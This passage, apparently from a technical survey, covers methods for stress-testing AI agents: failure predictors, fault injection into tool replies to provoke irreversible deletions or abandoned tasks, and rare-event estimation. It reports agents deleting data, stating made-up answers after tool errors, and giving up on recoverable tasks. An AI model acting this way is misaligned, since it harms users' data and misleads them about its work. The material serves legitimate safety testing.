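With a fixed alarm threshold, this raised the best accuracy from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps, and from 92.5% to 94.6% on ALFWorld's household tasks. These figures don't account for how late the alarm came. The gains over the simple predictor are small, but asking GPT-5.2 to judge the run after every turn cost at least 1,100 times as much per decision as either predictor. The predictor needs past runs with known outcomes, and it may need retraining when the agent or the kind of task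 changes. This could be a problem in a fault search, which constantly changes the conditions.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Divergent Paths*. They ran three models 50 times each on tasks from three benchmarks, keeping only tasks with both successes and failures. They turned each action and tool result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained simple classifiers on about 33 labelled runs of a task. The classifiers then predicted the outcomes of other runs of the same task with an AUROC of up to 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

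The paper's own model, Precog-RM, needs fewer examples of each new task. It learns from other tasks to place runs in a space where successes are far from failures. For a new task, it separately averages the positions of a few labelled successes and a few labelled failures, then compares how close a new run is to each average. With two examples of each kind, it did at least as well as the simple classifiers with eight.

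The complete runs include the ending, which is often the most revealing part. A version of Precog-RM trained on prefixes of runs makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 90%, it stopped 45% of runs early on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those. On the function-calling benchmark BFCL, it stopped 37% early and was correct for 90% of those. On AgentClinic, a medical benchmark, its early predictions were close to chance. Precog-RM also failed to transfer to benchmarks that were not in its training data.

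For a directed search, the two groups would be hits and misses instead of successes and failures. At a hit rate of 5%, collecting four hits takes about 80 runs, so this method can help find more hits of a known kind but is little help in finding the first.

### The agent's own confidence

A tester can get an agent's confidence by asking for it, which requires no training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step of long research tasks, and also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own words. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure averaged above 0.60, and at 90% of the way none reached 0.70.

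Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of plan. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for teachers of Nobel laureates, and found the right man only when it combined the two searches. Its early confidence of 65% to 70% applied to a search it later dropped. On the English web-search benchmark BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such change.

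Confidence was more informative on tasks where actions had lasting effects. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a command line, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. An agent that has already altered files can't drop a plan as easily as one that has only read web pages. Fault searches often involve tasks with lasting effects, so the results on research tasks may understate how informative confidence is for them.

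Multiplying the confidence scores of separate steps does not fix the problem. Twenty steps at 95% give 0.95²⁰, or 36%, but this is the chance that all twenty succeed only if each 95% is the chance that the step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an early error can remain hidden, so later scores may not take it into account. The paper also notes that entropy, a measure of how evenly a model's probability is spread over possible actions, may be high simply because several actions would work equally well.

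Agents are also slow to recognise that a task has become hopeless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed five models their own unfinished runs and asked them to estimate how much more budget they would need or declare the task impossible. In runs that later failed, the models still considered success feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Most of their warnings came in the last fifth of the budget.

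Low confidence may predict abandonment better than it predicts deletion. An agent that believes the task is impossible has a reason to stop, while one that wrongly believes a database is disposable may delete it with complete confidence. Neither connection has been tested in a search over faults.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can look accurate without using any information from the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from the web framework Django. An agent solved the first task in nine of ten attempts and the second in one of ten. A predictor can look accurate here by giving every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9, whatever happens during the run.

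Ten failures and ten successes make 100 failure-success pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and their scores are tied, which counts as half right. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor cannot distinguish between runs of the same task.

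Large benchmarks make this worse because they contain so many tasks. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed in detail, more than 99.9% of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. On one collection of coding runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 within a task.

Published predictors showed the same pattern. EarlyEval reached up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 within a task over the first five steps. Probes of hidden states averaged about 0.51 within a task over the first ten turns. These results cast doubt on how much information the abort cascade described earlier gets from the run itself. Its savings may come partly from recognising tasks that the agent usually fails.

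A search over faults on one task has to compare those faults with each other, which these predictors fail to do. If a predictor's score reflects only how hard the task is, every fault on that task gets the same score. The search would then choose among the faults at random, even if the predictor's published AUROC is high.

Faults create a similar confound. A predictor may learn that missing tools usually cause failure and ignore what the agent does. Its score would help a tester choose between a missing tool and a timeout, but not between two runs with the same missing tool. A tester should therefore check separately whether the score ranks faults correctly within a task and whether it ranks runs correctly when the task and fault are the same.

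Knowing which tasks are hard helps when the search can choose among tasks. In one simulation with a fixed number of tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved 162 tasks by favouring those with the best expected return, compared with 53 by taking every task in turn. In a separate test, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising runs did no better than choosing tasks this way alone. They calculated that the monitor would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 after five turns to be useful there.

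### Why the findings disagree

The hopeful and sceptical studies mostly measured different things:

| Study | Signal | Runs compared | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill and colleagues | Actions and tool results, with labelled runs of the task | Same task | Up to 0.95 on complete runs |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Behaviour, text or hidden states, without labelled runs of the task | Same task and model | About 0.50 to 0.55 in the first five turns |
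| Li and colleagues, research tasks | Stated confidence | All tasks in a benchmark | At most 0.60 halfway, 0.85 at the end |
| Li and colleagues, command-line tasks | Stated confidence | All tasks in a benchmark | 0.66 to 0.78 halfway, 0.79 to 0.87 at the end |

Timing explains part of the gap. On one set of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. But even with complete runs, their predictors reached only 0.59 on one collection and 0.66 on another. The most likely reason for Gill and colleagues' much higher figures is that they used labelled runs of the same task, since a warning sign in one task may be a normal step in another. However, the benchmarks and agents also differed.

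Li and colleagues' results on research tasks are weaker than they look, because they compared runs across different tasks. Confidence could have predicted outcomes better simply because it was lower on hard questions, but even so it predicted little halfway through a run.

Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were harder to predict for more capable models. The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.50 for the two strongest. A predictor that works well on a small model may therefore rank a leading model's runs poorly.

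Unlike most of these studies, a fault search produces many labelled runs of the same task as it goes. This favours an approach like Gill and colleagues' once the search has found some hits.

### Failure is not the target outcome

Nearly all of these predictors estimate whether the agent will fail its task. Most failures involve no deletion, and some harmful runs succeed at the task, as many did in the VeriHarm tests. A search that measured distance by the risk of task failure would rank those harmful but successful runs among the farthest from the target.

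Abandonment is closer to ordinary failure, but the two still differ. A predictor trained on failures would tend to give a high score both to an agent that confidently submits a wrong answer and to one that stops because the task has become impossible, though neither has abandoned the task.

The tester therefore has to train the predictor on the oracle's verdicts for the target condition. Until there are enough hits for that, the tester can use milestone counts to choose which states to test, then restart from those states to check whether they lead to the outcome more often.

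## Running the search over faults: a worked example

At the start of a search there are no hits to train a predictor on, so the tester has to rely on milestone counts and a good choice of faults. Take an invented case. Every month, an agent copies a company's paid invoices to an archive, verifies the copies and deletes the originals. The target condition is that the agent has deleted an original of which no intact copy exists. The search has eight steps:

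1. Save a snapshot of the environment, so that every run starts from the same state.
2. List the faults that the search may use.
3. Run the task several times without faults.
4. Run it a few times with each fault alone.
5. Check every run with the oracle and count its unmet milestones.
6. Combine the faults with the lowest counts and run the combinations.
7. Repeat every hit from the original snapshot.
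8. Record the case so that someone else can run it.

### Preparing the environment and the faults

A snapshot has to hold more than the files the agent edits. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested this on a coding task that depends on a database outside the project's folder. New agents completed the task in four of five attempts when they started from a full snapshot of a half-finished run, and in none when they received only the changed code. *DeltaBox* (2026) adds that the memory of running programs is also part of the state. *Planarian* (2026) captures local and remote state together and gives each attempt its own isolated branch. For the invoices, the snapshot would cover the source folder, the archive, the database that indexes them and the simulated clock. Each run also needs a new agent, because when Planarian rolls an environment back, the agent still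 remembers its earlier attempts.

The list should contain only faults that could happen in the real deployment. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) takes its faults from logs. Of the 177,700 tool results its agents received across nine benchmarks, 24,510 were errors, which the paper sorts into eight families. No fault may itself delete an invoice, because the run would then meet the target condition without any mistake by the agent.

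Each entry names the tool, the call that triggers the fault, the exact reply and how long the fault lasts. *When Tools Fail* (2026) sets the false reply for each task in advance, so every model gets the same one. If the agent can choose among several equivalent tools, the fault applies to whichever it calls first. The fault's duration determines whether a retry can succeed. In the experiments in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a retry after a timeout, a network error or a locked database succeeds half the time, but a missing permission persists across retries.

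The fault-free runs show whether the agent can do the job and whether it sometimes loses invoices even without an injected fault. He et al. inject a fault only after the same agent has solved the task without one.

Even a well-specified fault may do nothing. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 faulted runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. Their truncation fault fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, for instance because the result had only one row. The tester should replace such runs, because they are not evidence that a fault is harmless. Kraishan tests the injector before collecting any data, confirming that clean runs stay clean, that each fault fires exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that a corrupted reply leaves the environment untouched.

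*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) reduces the other differences between runs by recording every tool reply in a clean run, then replaying those replies to the agent with one of them changed. Once the agent makes a call that is not in the recording, its calls go to the real tools. Replay suits tasks that only read data. In the invoice task, a recorded reply might list files the agent has already deleted in the current run, so live calls in a restored snapshot are safer. AgentCheck also injects only one fault at a time, which leaves combinations untested.

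The oracle should read the storage directly. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) keeps a record of what happened at the target system, separate from the log of the software that runs the agent's actions. The two can differ when an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. In trials with lost or delayed replies, a simple setup repeated the action in 66 of 100 cases, while one that gave each action a lasting identity never did. Xu replayed fixed model responses, so these figures measure the software around an agent rather than the agent's judgement, but a lost confirmation still belongs on the fault list.

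### Which faults to try first

For deletions and other irreversible actions, the best-supported starting fault is a truncated result. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling the flight reservation of a named passenger. In some runs two reservations matched the name, so an agent that acted without asking could cancel the wrong one. The group varied what the search tool returned and counted how often agents carried out the irreversible action:

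| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One record and no sign of another | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |

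The earlier agents often went ahead even when the result showed that a second record existed. The newest models stopped at almost any warning, but when there was no warning, they acted as if only one record existed. A search against a current model should therefore use truncation that leaves no trace in the result.

Silent truncation is also realistic. Zhao and colleagues surveyed lookup tools and found that about two in five of those that cap their results don't indicate that more records exist. Nearly all of these tools return at least ten records, though, so the fault is plausible only where the full list is longer than that, as in a folder with dozens of invoices.

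Kaynar and colleagues found a similar pattern for a different outcome, wrong answers stated as fact. Truncated results led to such answers in 38.3% of runs, and denied permissions in 15.3%. When a tool returned truncated or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

The evidence suggests that temporary tool errors can lead agents to abandon tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, tested agents on 47 tasks in simulated applications whose tools sometimes fail. They use the term "strategic defeatism" for a recurring pattern in which an agent treats a recoverable error as final and stops. In one task, the agent had to like a contact's latest post. The tool returned a network error with advice to try again, but GPT-5.1 told the user it couldn't complete the action. The reference solution calls another tool to speed up the network, then tries again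 and succeeds. This run has all three parts of an abandoned task, since the agent ended it, the post had no new like, and the goal was still achievable.

GPT-5.1 solved 19% of the tasks and averaged 2.55 successful tool calls per task. Gemini 3 Flash solved 55% and averaged 10.23. Newer models have replaced both, so a tester should first check whether the agent being tested still gives up this way.

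### Sixty faults and six dangerous pairs

Suppose the invoice task has 60 allowed faults, and no single one causes the target outcome, because the agent's verification catches a bad copy. Three of the faults leave the archive incomplete. The copying tool may skip a file and still report success, write only half of a file, or overwrite one invoice with another of the same name. Two more faults can hide the missing data from the agent. The verification tool may return a truncated list of mismatches, or the result of an earlier check that passed. Combining each of the three copying faults with each of the two verification faults gives six dangerous pairs, and each pair causes the target outcome in 30% of runs.

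Sixty faults form 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs. A run with a randomly chosen pair therefore produces a hit with probability

(6 / 1,770) × 0.3 ≈ 0.00102

On average that takes about 983 runs per hit, which would cost roughly $700 to $3,500 at the SWE-bench prices given earlier.

A directed search can use three milestones:

1. The archive lacks an intact copy of some invoice when the agent begins to verify.
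2. The verification result would hide such a gap.
3. The agent deletes the original of an invoice that has no intact copy.

A fault-free run meets none of the three milestones. A copying fault meets the first, and a hiding fault meets the second. The second is easy to miss because truncating the list of mismatches has no visible effect when there are no mismatches. To check for it after each run, the tester can copy the environment, remove one archived invoice from the copy and call the verification tool there with the fault active. If the tool still reports that everything matches, the second milestone is met.

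The search runs each of the 60 faults three times, which takes 180 runs. It keeps the eight faults with the fewest unmet milestones. With luck, these are the five useful ones and three others that met a milestone by chance. The eight faults form 28 pairs, and running each pair five times takes another 140 runs, for a total of 320.

If all six dangerous pairs are among the 28, the search runs them 30 times in total, and the expected number of hits is nine. The chance of missing the outcome in all 30 runs is 0.7³⁰, or about 0.00002. A random search with the same 320 runs reaches the outcome at least once about 28% of the time (1 − 0.99898³²⁰).

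For each pair that produced a hit, the tester then repeats the run from the original snapshot, first without one fault and then without the other, to see whether both are needed.

### When the filter drops the answer

This advantage depends on which eight faults the search keeps. If they include only one dangerous pair, that pair gets five runs and the chance of a miss rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%. If they include none, the search never succeeds, no matter how often it repeats the 28 pairs.

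A small scoring mistake can cause this. If the tester counts milestones in order and stops at the first unmet one, a hiding fault on its own scores zero, the same as a fault that does nothing, because it leaves the archive complete. The filter would then keep the three copying faults and probably discard both of their partners. When screening single faults for later combination, the tester should therefore count all the milestones a fault meets, whatever their order.

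The search can also discard a useful fault by chance. If a fault meets its milestone in only 20% of runs, all three runs will miss it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). AFLGo's annealing keeps spending some effort on distant seeds throughout a search, but this search never runs a discarded fault again.

Graviet and Shah found that a guided search can do worse than an unguided one. They gave two methods the same number of tokens for 25 attempts at coding tasks. One always started from scratch, while the other restarted from saved states that showed signs of progress, such as edited files or test activity. Starting from scratch solved 17 of the 25, and restarting from saved states solved 6. The signs of progress often pointed to states with a plausible but wrong solution, and the new agent kept building on it.

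The restarts were also less effective because the first attempt, which produced the saved states, used up part of the budget, and because each new agent had to work out what its predecessor had been doing. The invoice search avoids this last problem because every run starts at the beginning. But its measure of progress is similarly rough, so it needs some protection against a bad filter.

### How much of the budget to leave undirected

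In a search this small, spending some runs on random pairs does little to protect against the filter dropping dangerous pairs. If it has dropped all of them, 56 random pairs from outside the 28 have only about a 6% chance of producing a hit.

Mixed pairs, which combine a kept fault with a discarded one, are a better use of those runs. There are 8 × 52 = 416. If the filter kept the copying faults and discarded the hiding faults, all six dangerous pairs are among these 416, so a run on a mixed pair is about four times as likely to produce a hit as a run on a random pair.

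Each run on a mixed pair uses one of the 140 runs set aside for the kept pairs. The table shows the chance of at least one hit for different ways of dividing those runs. In the third column, the filter kept one copying fault and one hiding fault. In the fourth, it kept all three copying faults and no hiding fault. The average treats these two cases as equally likely.

| Runs per kept pair | Runs on mixed pairs | One dangerous pair kept | None kept | Average |
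|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 83% | 0% | 42% |
| 4 | 28 | 77% | 12% | 44% |
| 3 | 56 | 70% | 22% | 46% |
| 2 | 84 | 59% | 31% | 45% |
| 1 | 112 | 46% | 40% | 43% |

The best division reserves 56 of the 320 runs for mixed pairs. That is about a sixth, close to the fifth of its picks that CONTRA spreads evenly over its archive. Any reserve from 28 to 84 runs gives nearly the same average. If the filter kept all six dangerous pairs, the reserve does almost no harm, since three runs per pair still miss the outcome only 0.2% of the time. If the 56 runs used wholly random pairs instead of mixed ones, the average would fall to about 36%, which is worse than with no reserve.

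The right share to reserve depends on the total number of runs and how much the tester trusts the filter. With 640 runs, the same calculation gives a best reserve of about half, because each further repeat of the same 28 pairs adds less. A tester who has already seen the filter pick out useful faults on similar tasks can reserve less.

Mixed pairs cannot help if the filter dropped all five useful faults. The dangerous pairs are then among the 1,326 that combine two discarded faults, and 56 runs on those pairs would find one about 7% of the time. A large search should still include some of them, since no other pairs would reveal such a failure.

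A better filter would also reduce the need for a reserve. The search could keep the four best faults for each of the first two milestones and pair only across the two groups. That gives 16 pairs instead of 28, so running each pair five times takes 80 runs instead of 140. It also prevents copying faults from taking every place and leaving no hiding faults. This design follows reasonably from the example, but no one has tested it on agents.

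### The same search for abandoned tasks

The tester can look for abandonment in the invoice task by keeping the same snapshot and changing the fault list and the milestones. The new list would start with temporary errors on the copy, verify and delete calls, and the new milestones would be the three parts of an abandoned task.

Kaynar and colleagues' results help rank the candidates, because each of their tasks had a planned way around the fault. Agents still ended without a result in 78.1% of runs with a denied permission, 38.6% with a locked database, 27.8% with a network error and 25.3% with a timeout. These figures are upper limits on how often agents gave up, because they include runs in which the agent never gave an answer, some of which may have run out of steps.

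A single fault may be enough here, so the tester should repeat promising single faults before combining any.

The number of retries also affects whether stopping was reasonable. If each retry succeeds half the time, an agent that stops after one failed retry had a good chance of succeeding with a few more. Five retries in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time, so an agent that stops after five failures has better reason to think the tool is down. Both kinds of run still need the final-state check described earlier.

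The test should use the same harness as the real deployment, because some harnesses retry failed calls before the error reaches the model. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to an agent running Llama 3.3, it passed all ten of their timeout scenarios instead of three. With such a harness, a short outage may never reach the model, so the search should try longer ones.

### What a found case has to record

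A confirmed hit can become a training environment, in which a model practises the task and gets a reward for handling the faults well. For that, another team has to be able to run it exactly as the search did. The record should contain:

- the snapshot, the task, the system prompt and the full tool descriptions
- the model, its settings, the harness version and the limits on steps and time
- for each fault, the call that triggers it, the exact reply, how long it lasts and any random seed
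- the oracle and the list of who may restore a deleted file, and how
- every run with these faults, including the misses and the runs in which a fault did not fire
- the matching runs without faults
- at least one run in which a careful agent finishes the task with the faults active

The record should include the exact wording, because small changes to it can change the result. In He and colleagues' test with the falsely reported flight change, the agent reread the reservation in 61 of 115 runs, but in only 18 after a cue to do so was removed. The number of runs in which it relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. Rewriting the tool's messages could therefore make the case much easier or harder.

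The run by a careful agent matters most for training. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, no agent can be more cautious in one case than in the other before it asks the user. The same reasoning applies to the archive. If every available tool reports an intact copy whether or not one exists, a model cannot learn when deletion is safe. It can only learn to always delete, or to always ask or refuse.

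He and colleagues guard against this with what they call a witness. A witness is a continuation from the point of the fault, with the fault still active, that reveals the truth before the agent relies on the false information. It may use only the normal tools and permissions, and only information the agent could have seen. A clean run does not count, because it doesn't show that anyone could have noticed the fault.

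Unlike their witness, the witness for a training case must complete the task. For the invoices, a careful agent might open the archive folder, count the files and find one missing despite the clean verification report. It would copy that invoice again, open the new copy and only then delete the original. If the copying fault is permanent and no other tool can make the copy, the best result is to keep that original, report the problem and finish the rest. The scoring rule must count this as success, or training would reward the deletion that the case is meant to prevent.

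The tester can script the careful run or let a stronger agent look for it. Agent-Reflex similarly keeps a faulted task only if it has a recovery that a program can verify. If nobody finds a careful run, the case may still be solvable, but it should stay out of the training set until someone does.

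## Estimating how often the outcome happens

A confirmed case shows that an outcome can happen, but not how often. In the invoice example, the expected result of the directed search is nine hits in 320 runs, or about 3%. That rate depends on which faults the search selects, so the company cannot use it to estimate how often it would lose an invoice.

To estimate how often the outcome happens, the tester has to know how often the faults occur in use. Suppose a skipped file and a truncated list of mismatches each occur in one monthly run out of 1,000, and the two together cause a loss 30% of the time. If the faults are independent, they coincide once in a million runs, and this pair causes 0.3 losses per million runs. If one overloaded server causes both, they may coincide once in 1,000 runs, and the rate is 300 per million, even though the search would find the same hit.

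Cases chosen because they cause trouble also predict trends poorly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. They then used the share of these replies that showed misbehavior to forecast the rate after release. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast got the direction right in 92% of cases. Accuracy was close to chance, at 54%, for forecasts based on prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them.

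Replaying ordinary use works until the outcome becomes too rare to show up. If an outcome has probability p, the relative error of an estimate from n direct runs is

√((1 − p)/(pn))

With p = 0.0001 and 4,000 runs, the relative standard error is 158%. The tester expects 0.4 hits and sees none about two thirds of the time. Seeing none rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,300, with 95% confidence.

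### Breaking a rare outcome into common steps

A directed search already spends extra runs on states close to the outcome. The same distance can support an estimate if the tester keeps track of how much extra effort each state received and corrects for it. Adaptive multilevel splitting does this by turning one rare event into a series of fairly common ones:

1. Start 1,000 runs under the conditions of real use, and record how close each one came to the outcome.
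2. Set the first level at the distance that the closest tenth reached.
3. Keep those 100 runs and drop the other 900.
4. Refill the places with 900 copies. Each copy repeats a kept run up to the point where it first reached the level, then continues from there with fresh random choices.
5. Set the next level so that a tenth of the new 1,000 runs pass it, and repeat.
6. When at least a tenth of the runs reach the outcome itself, stop. Multiply the share that reached it by 0.1 for every earlier level.

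Suppose each group has 1,000 runs, a tenth of the runs pass each of three levels, and a tenth of the last group reach the outcome. The estimate is then 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. Under ideal conditions, each share has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5%. The squares of these errors add up, so the relative error of the product is √(4 × 0.009), or about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 278,000 runs to reach the same relative error. Splitting needs 1,000 runs for the first group and 900 new ones for each of the other three, or 3,700 in all.

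Another version replaces a single run at a time. *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* describes it for N runs. The tester deletes the run whose closest approach was the farthest from the outcome, then copies another run from the point where it got past that distance. This continues until every run reaches the outcome. If it takes J replacements, the estimate is

(1 − 1/N)^J

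With 100 runs and 916 replacements, this again gives about 0.0001. The estimate is correct on average even if the distance measure is poor, but any single estimate may then be far off.

When the randomness is in the input, there is no halfway point from which to restart. The tester instead makes a small change to a copied input and keeps the change only if the new run still reaches the current level. The changes must also follow a rule that preserves how common each kind of input is in the original distribution, or the copies would drift toward inputs that users rarely send.

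*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this version to measure how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the three levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the last group reached 20,000, which gave an estimated probability of 0.000335 from 3,700 responses. The same number of direct samples would contain about one response that long. For four pairings of an open model with an unwanted behaviour common enough to check by direct sampling, the average of five splitting estimates fell within the 95% interval from the direct samples.

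The prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers and a small model's vocabulary, so the estimates don't measure the rate in real use. Replacing the small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. A rate depends on both the model and the inputs, just as the rate of lost invoices depends on both the agent and the faults it encounters.

### What the 19% takes for granted

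The ideal error holds only if the 1,000 runs at each level are independent draws from all runs that would reach that level. Copied runs are not independent, because they share their early steps. This adds little error if all the kept runs have about the same chance of reaching the outcome, as they would if the distance used were the ideal one, the true chance of reaching the outcome.

A worse distance groups promising runs with runs that can no longer reach the outcome. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 starting runs pass the first level, but on average only one of them can still reach the outcome, and that run has a 10% chance of doing so. The overall probability is again 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. But in 37% of attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), the first group contains no useful run, and the estimate is zero however many copies the tester makes. Even if the later steps added no error, the relative error would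 be about 100% instead of 19%.

When the number of runs n is large, even the worst possible distance makes the error of splitting at most about 1.4 times that of n direct runs. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) gives the variance of direct sampling as p(1 − p)/n, and reports a proof that the variance of splitting never exceeds twice that, whatever the score. But splitting with n runs also requires computation for the restarts, so it compares less well when both methods use the same amount of computation.

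Loss of independence can be hard to see in the final result. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) simulates a particle that can move between two places through an upper or a lower channel. In one attempt with a poor score, all 20 final runs descended from only two of the original ones. Although they counted as 20 hits, they gave little more information about the early steps than two independent runs would. A tester should therefore count the ancestors of the final runs and repeat the procedure from new starting runs. The spread between those repetitions shows the real error, which the formula may greatly understate.

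Many runs also have the same milestone count, and Eshra and colleagues warn that such ties can bias the estimate when the levels are set during the run. The tester can avoid this by fixing one level per milestone in advance and measuring the share of runs that pass each. But a milestone reached in only one run out of 1,000 remains just as hard to observe, because there are no levels between milestones.

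### Estimates of one in a billion

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied some of the smallest probabilities in the 2026 work. They gave random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely next token. They tested 256 tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

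This method applies splitting to the model's hidden-state activations. It scores them by how far the target token trails the leading one. It keeps the activations with the smallest margins, copies them and shifts them slightly, using a fitted probability distribution to keep them close to values that real inputs produce. Any error in the fitted distribution carries over to the estimate, and some of the resulting activations may not correspond to any actual text.

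Parulekar and Liu compared their method with other estimators but did not calculate a gain over direct sampling. Their reference values came from about 4.3 billion direct samples per input distribution. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in that many samples, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

Parulekar and Liu's ranking of the methods depended on how they penalised errors. Methods that search for suitable inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which makes some common error measures infinite. They therefore introduced a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. With equal penalties, splitting was best on two of the three models and tied on the other. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, a simpler method that tends to guess too high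 did best. Someone deciding whether an agent may delete files could reasonably prefer that method, even though it is less accurate.

### Changing the model and correcting for it

Yang and colleagues take another approach, which they call iterative unalignment. They alter the model so that the rare outcome becomes common, then correct for the alteration:

1. Write a training signal that rises as the outcome gets more likely. For a rare word, this can be the average log-probability of that word at each position.
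2. Train a copy of the model to increase the signal, with a penalty for departing from the original. The penalty adjusts itself during training to keep the corrections in step 4 from varying too widely.
3. Freeze the altered model and draw new samples from it.
4. Give each hit a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

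If the original model produces a certain text with probability 10⁻⁸ and the altered model produces it with probability 10⁻³, each sample of that text from the altered model counts as 10⁻⁵ of a hit.

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events, using random continuations of 10 to 50 tokens from a fixed prompt. Each event was the appearance of a chosen word, several chosen words, or enough profanity to trigger a classifier. The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small, where the goal was for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The figures in the last column include training.

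| Event | Probability | Fewer samples than direct sampling | Gain in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word within 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | About 84,000 times | 949 times |
| "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, within 10 tokens | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,090 times | 35 times |
| The same three words in any order | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 196 times | 11 times |
| "the", "was" and "and" in that order, within 10 tokens | 2.59 × 10⁻³ | 12 times | 0.017 times |

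For the single rare words, about 1,100 samples replaced 92 million. In the last row, however, the method took about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling because of the training. It is worth using only when the outcome is rare enough to justify that training. The gains were smaller for combinations of words, which matters for agents because a harmful deletion also requires several things to happen in one run.

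The training signal can be imprecise as long as it covers every important route to the outcome. Yang and colleagues suggest using the delete command as the signal for a destructive deletion, even though some agents that issue it will lack the permission. The altered model wastes some samples on these failed attempts, but missing a route does more harm. If agents also destroy data by overwriting it, training on the delete command could make overwriting rarer, and most estimates would then be too low. The few samples that contained an overwrite would have very large weights, so an occasional estimate would be far too high.

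### Weights that follow each copy

A weighted ensemble leaves the model unchanged and redistributes effort among runs in progress. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses with equal weights that add up to 1. Every few tokens, they sort the unfinished responses into bins whose members should have similar chances of producing the outcome. They copy or drop responses so that each occupied bin holds about the same number, then split each bin's total weight equally among its responses. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that produced the outcome.

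Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses are in a promising bin and the other 990 are in an ordinary one, so the bins have weights of 0.01 and 0.99. After the redistribution, each bin holds 500 responses, and those in the promising bin weigh 0.00002 each. If 50 of them end in the outcome and none of the others do, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Dividing 50 by 1,000 without using the weights would give 5%, which is 50 times too high.

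The estimate is correct on average for any choice of bins, but the bins determine its error. Liu and colleagues measured this with a small story-writing model and an opening that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and they repeated it 40 times. A gain below 1 means that the method needed more samples than direct sampling:

| How the bins were chosen | Gain over direct sampling | Estimates of zero |
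|---|---|---|
| Internal representations first, toxicity score later | 2.16 | 2.9% |
| Toxicity score throughout | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| At random | 0.18 | 91.2% |

The toxicity score was a poor guide early on because it measures how toxic a text already is, not how likely it is to become toxic. A milestone count has the same weakness before an agent reaches its first milestone. The model's internal representations contained some information about how the story would develop, but the improvement was modest. With the best bins in the table, the typical error of one estimate was about 160% of the true value, compared with about 240% for direct sampling.

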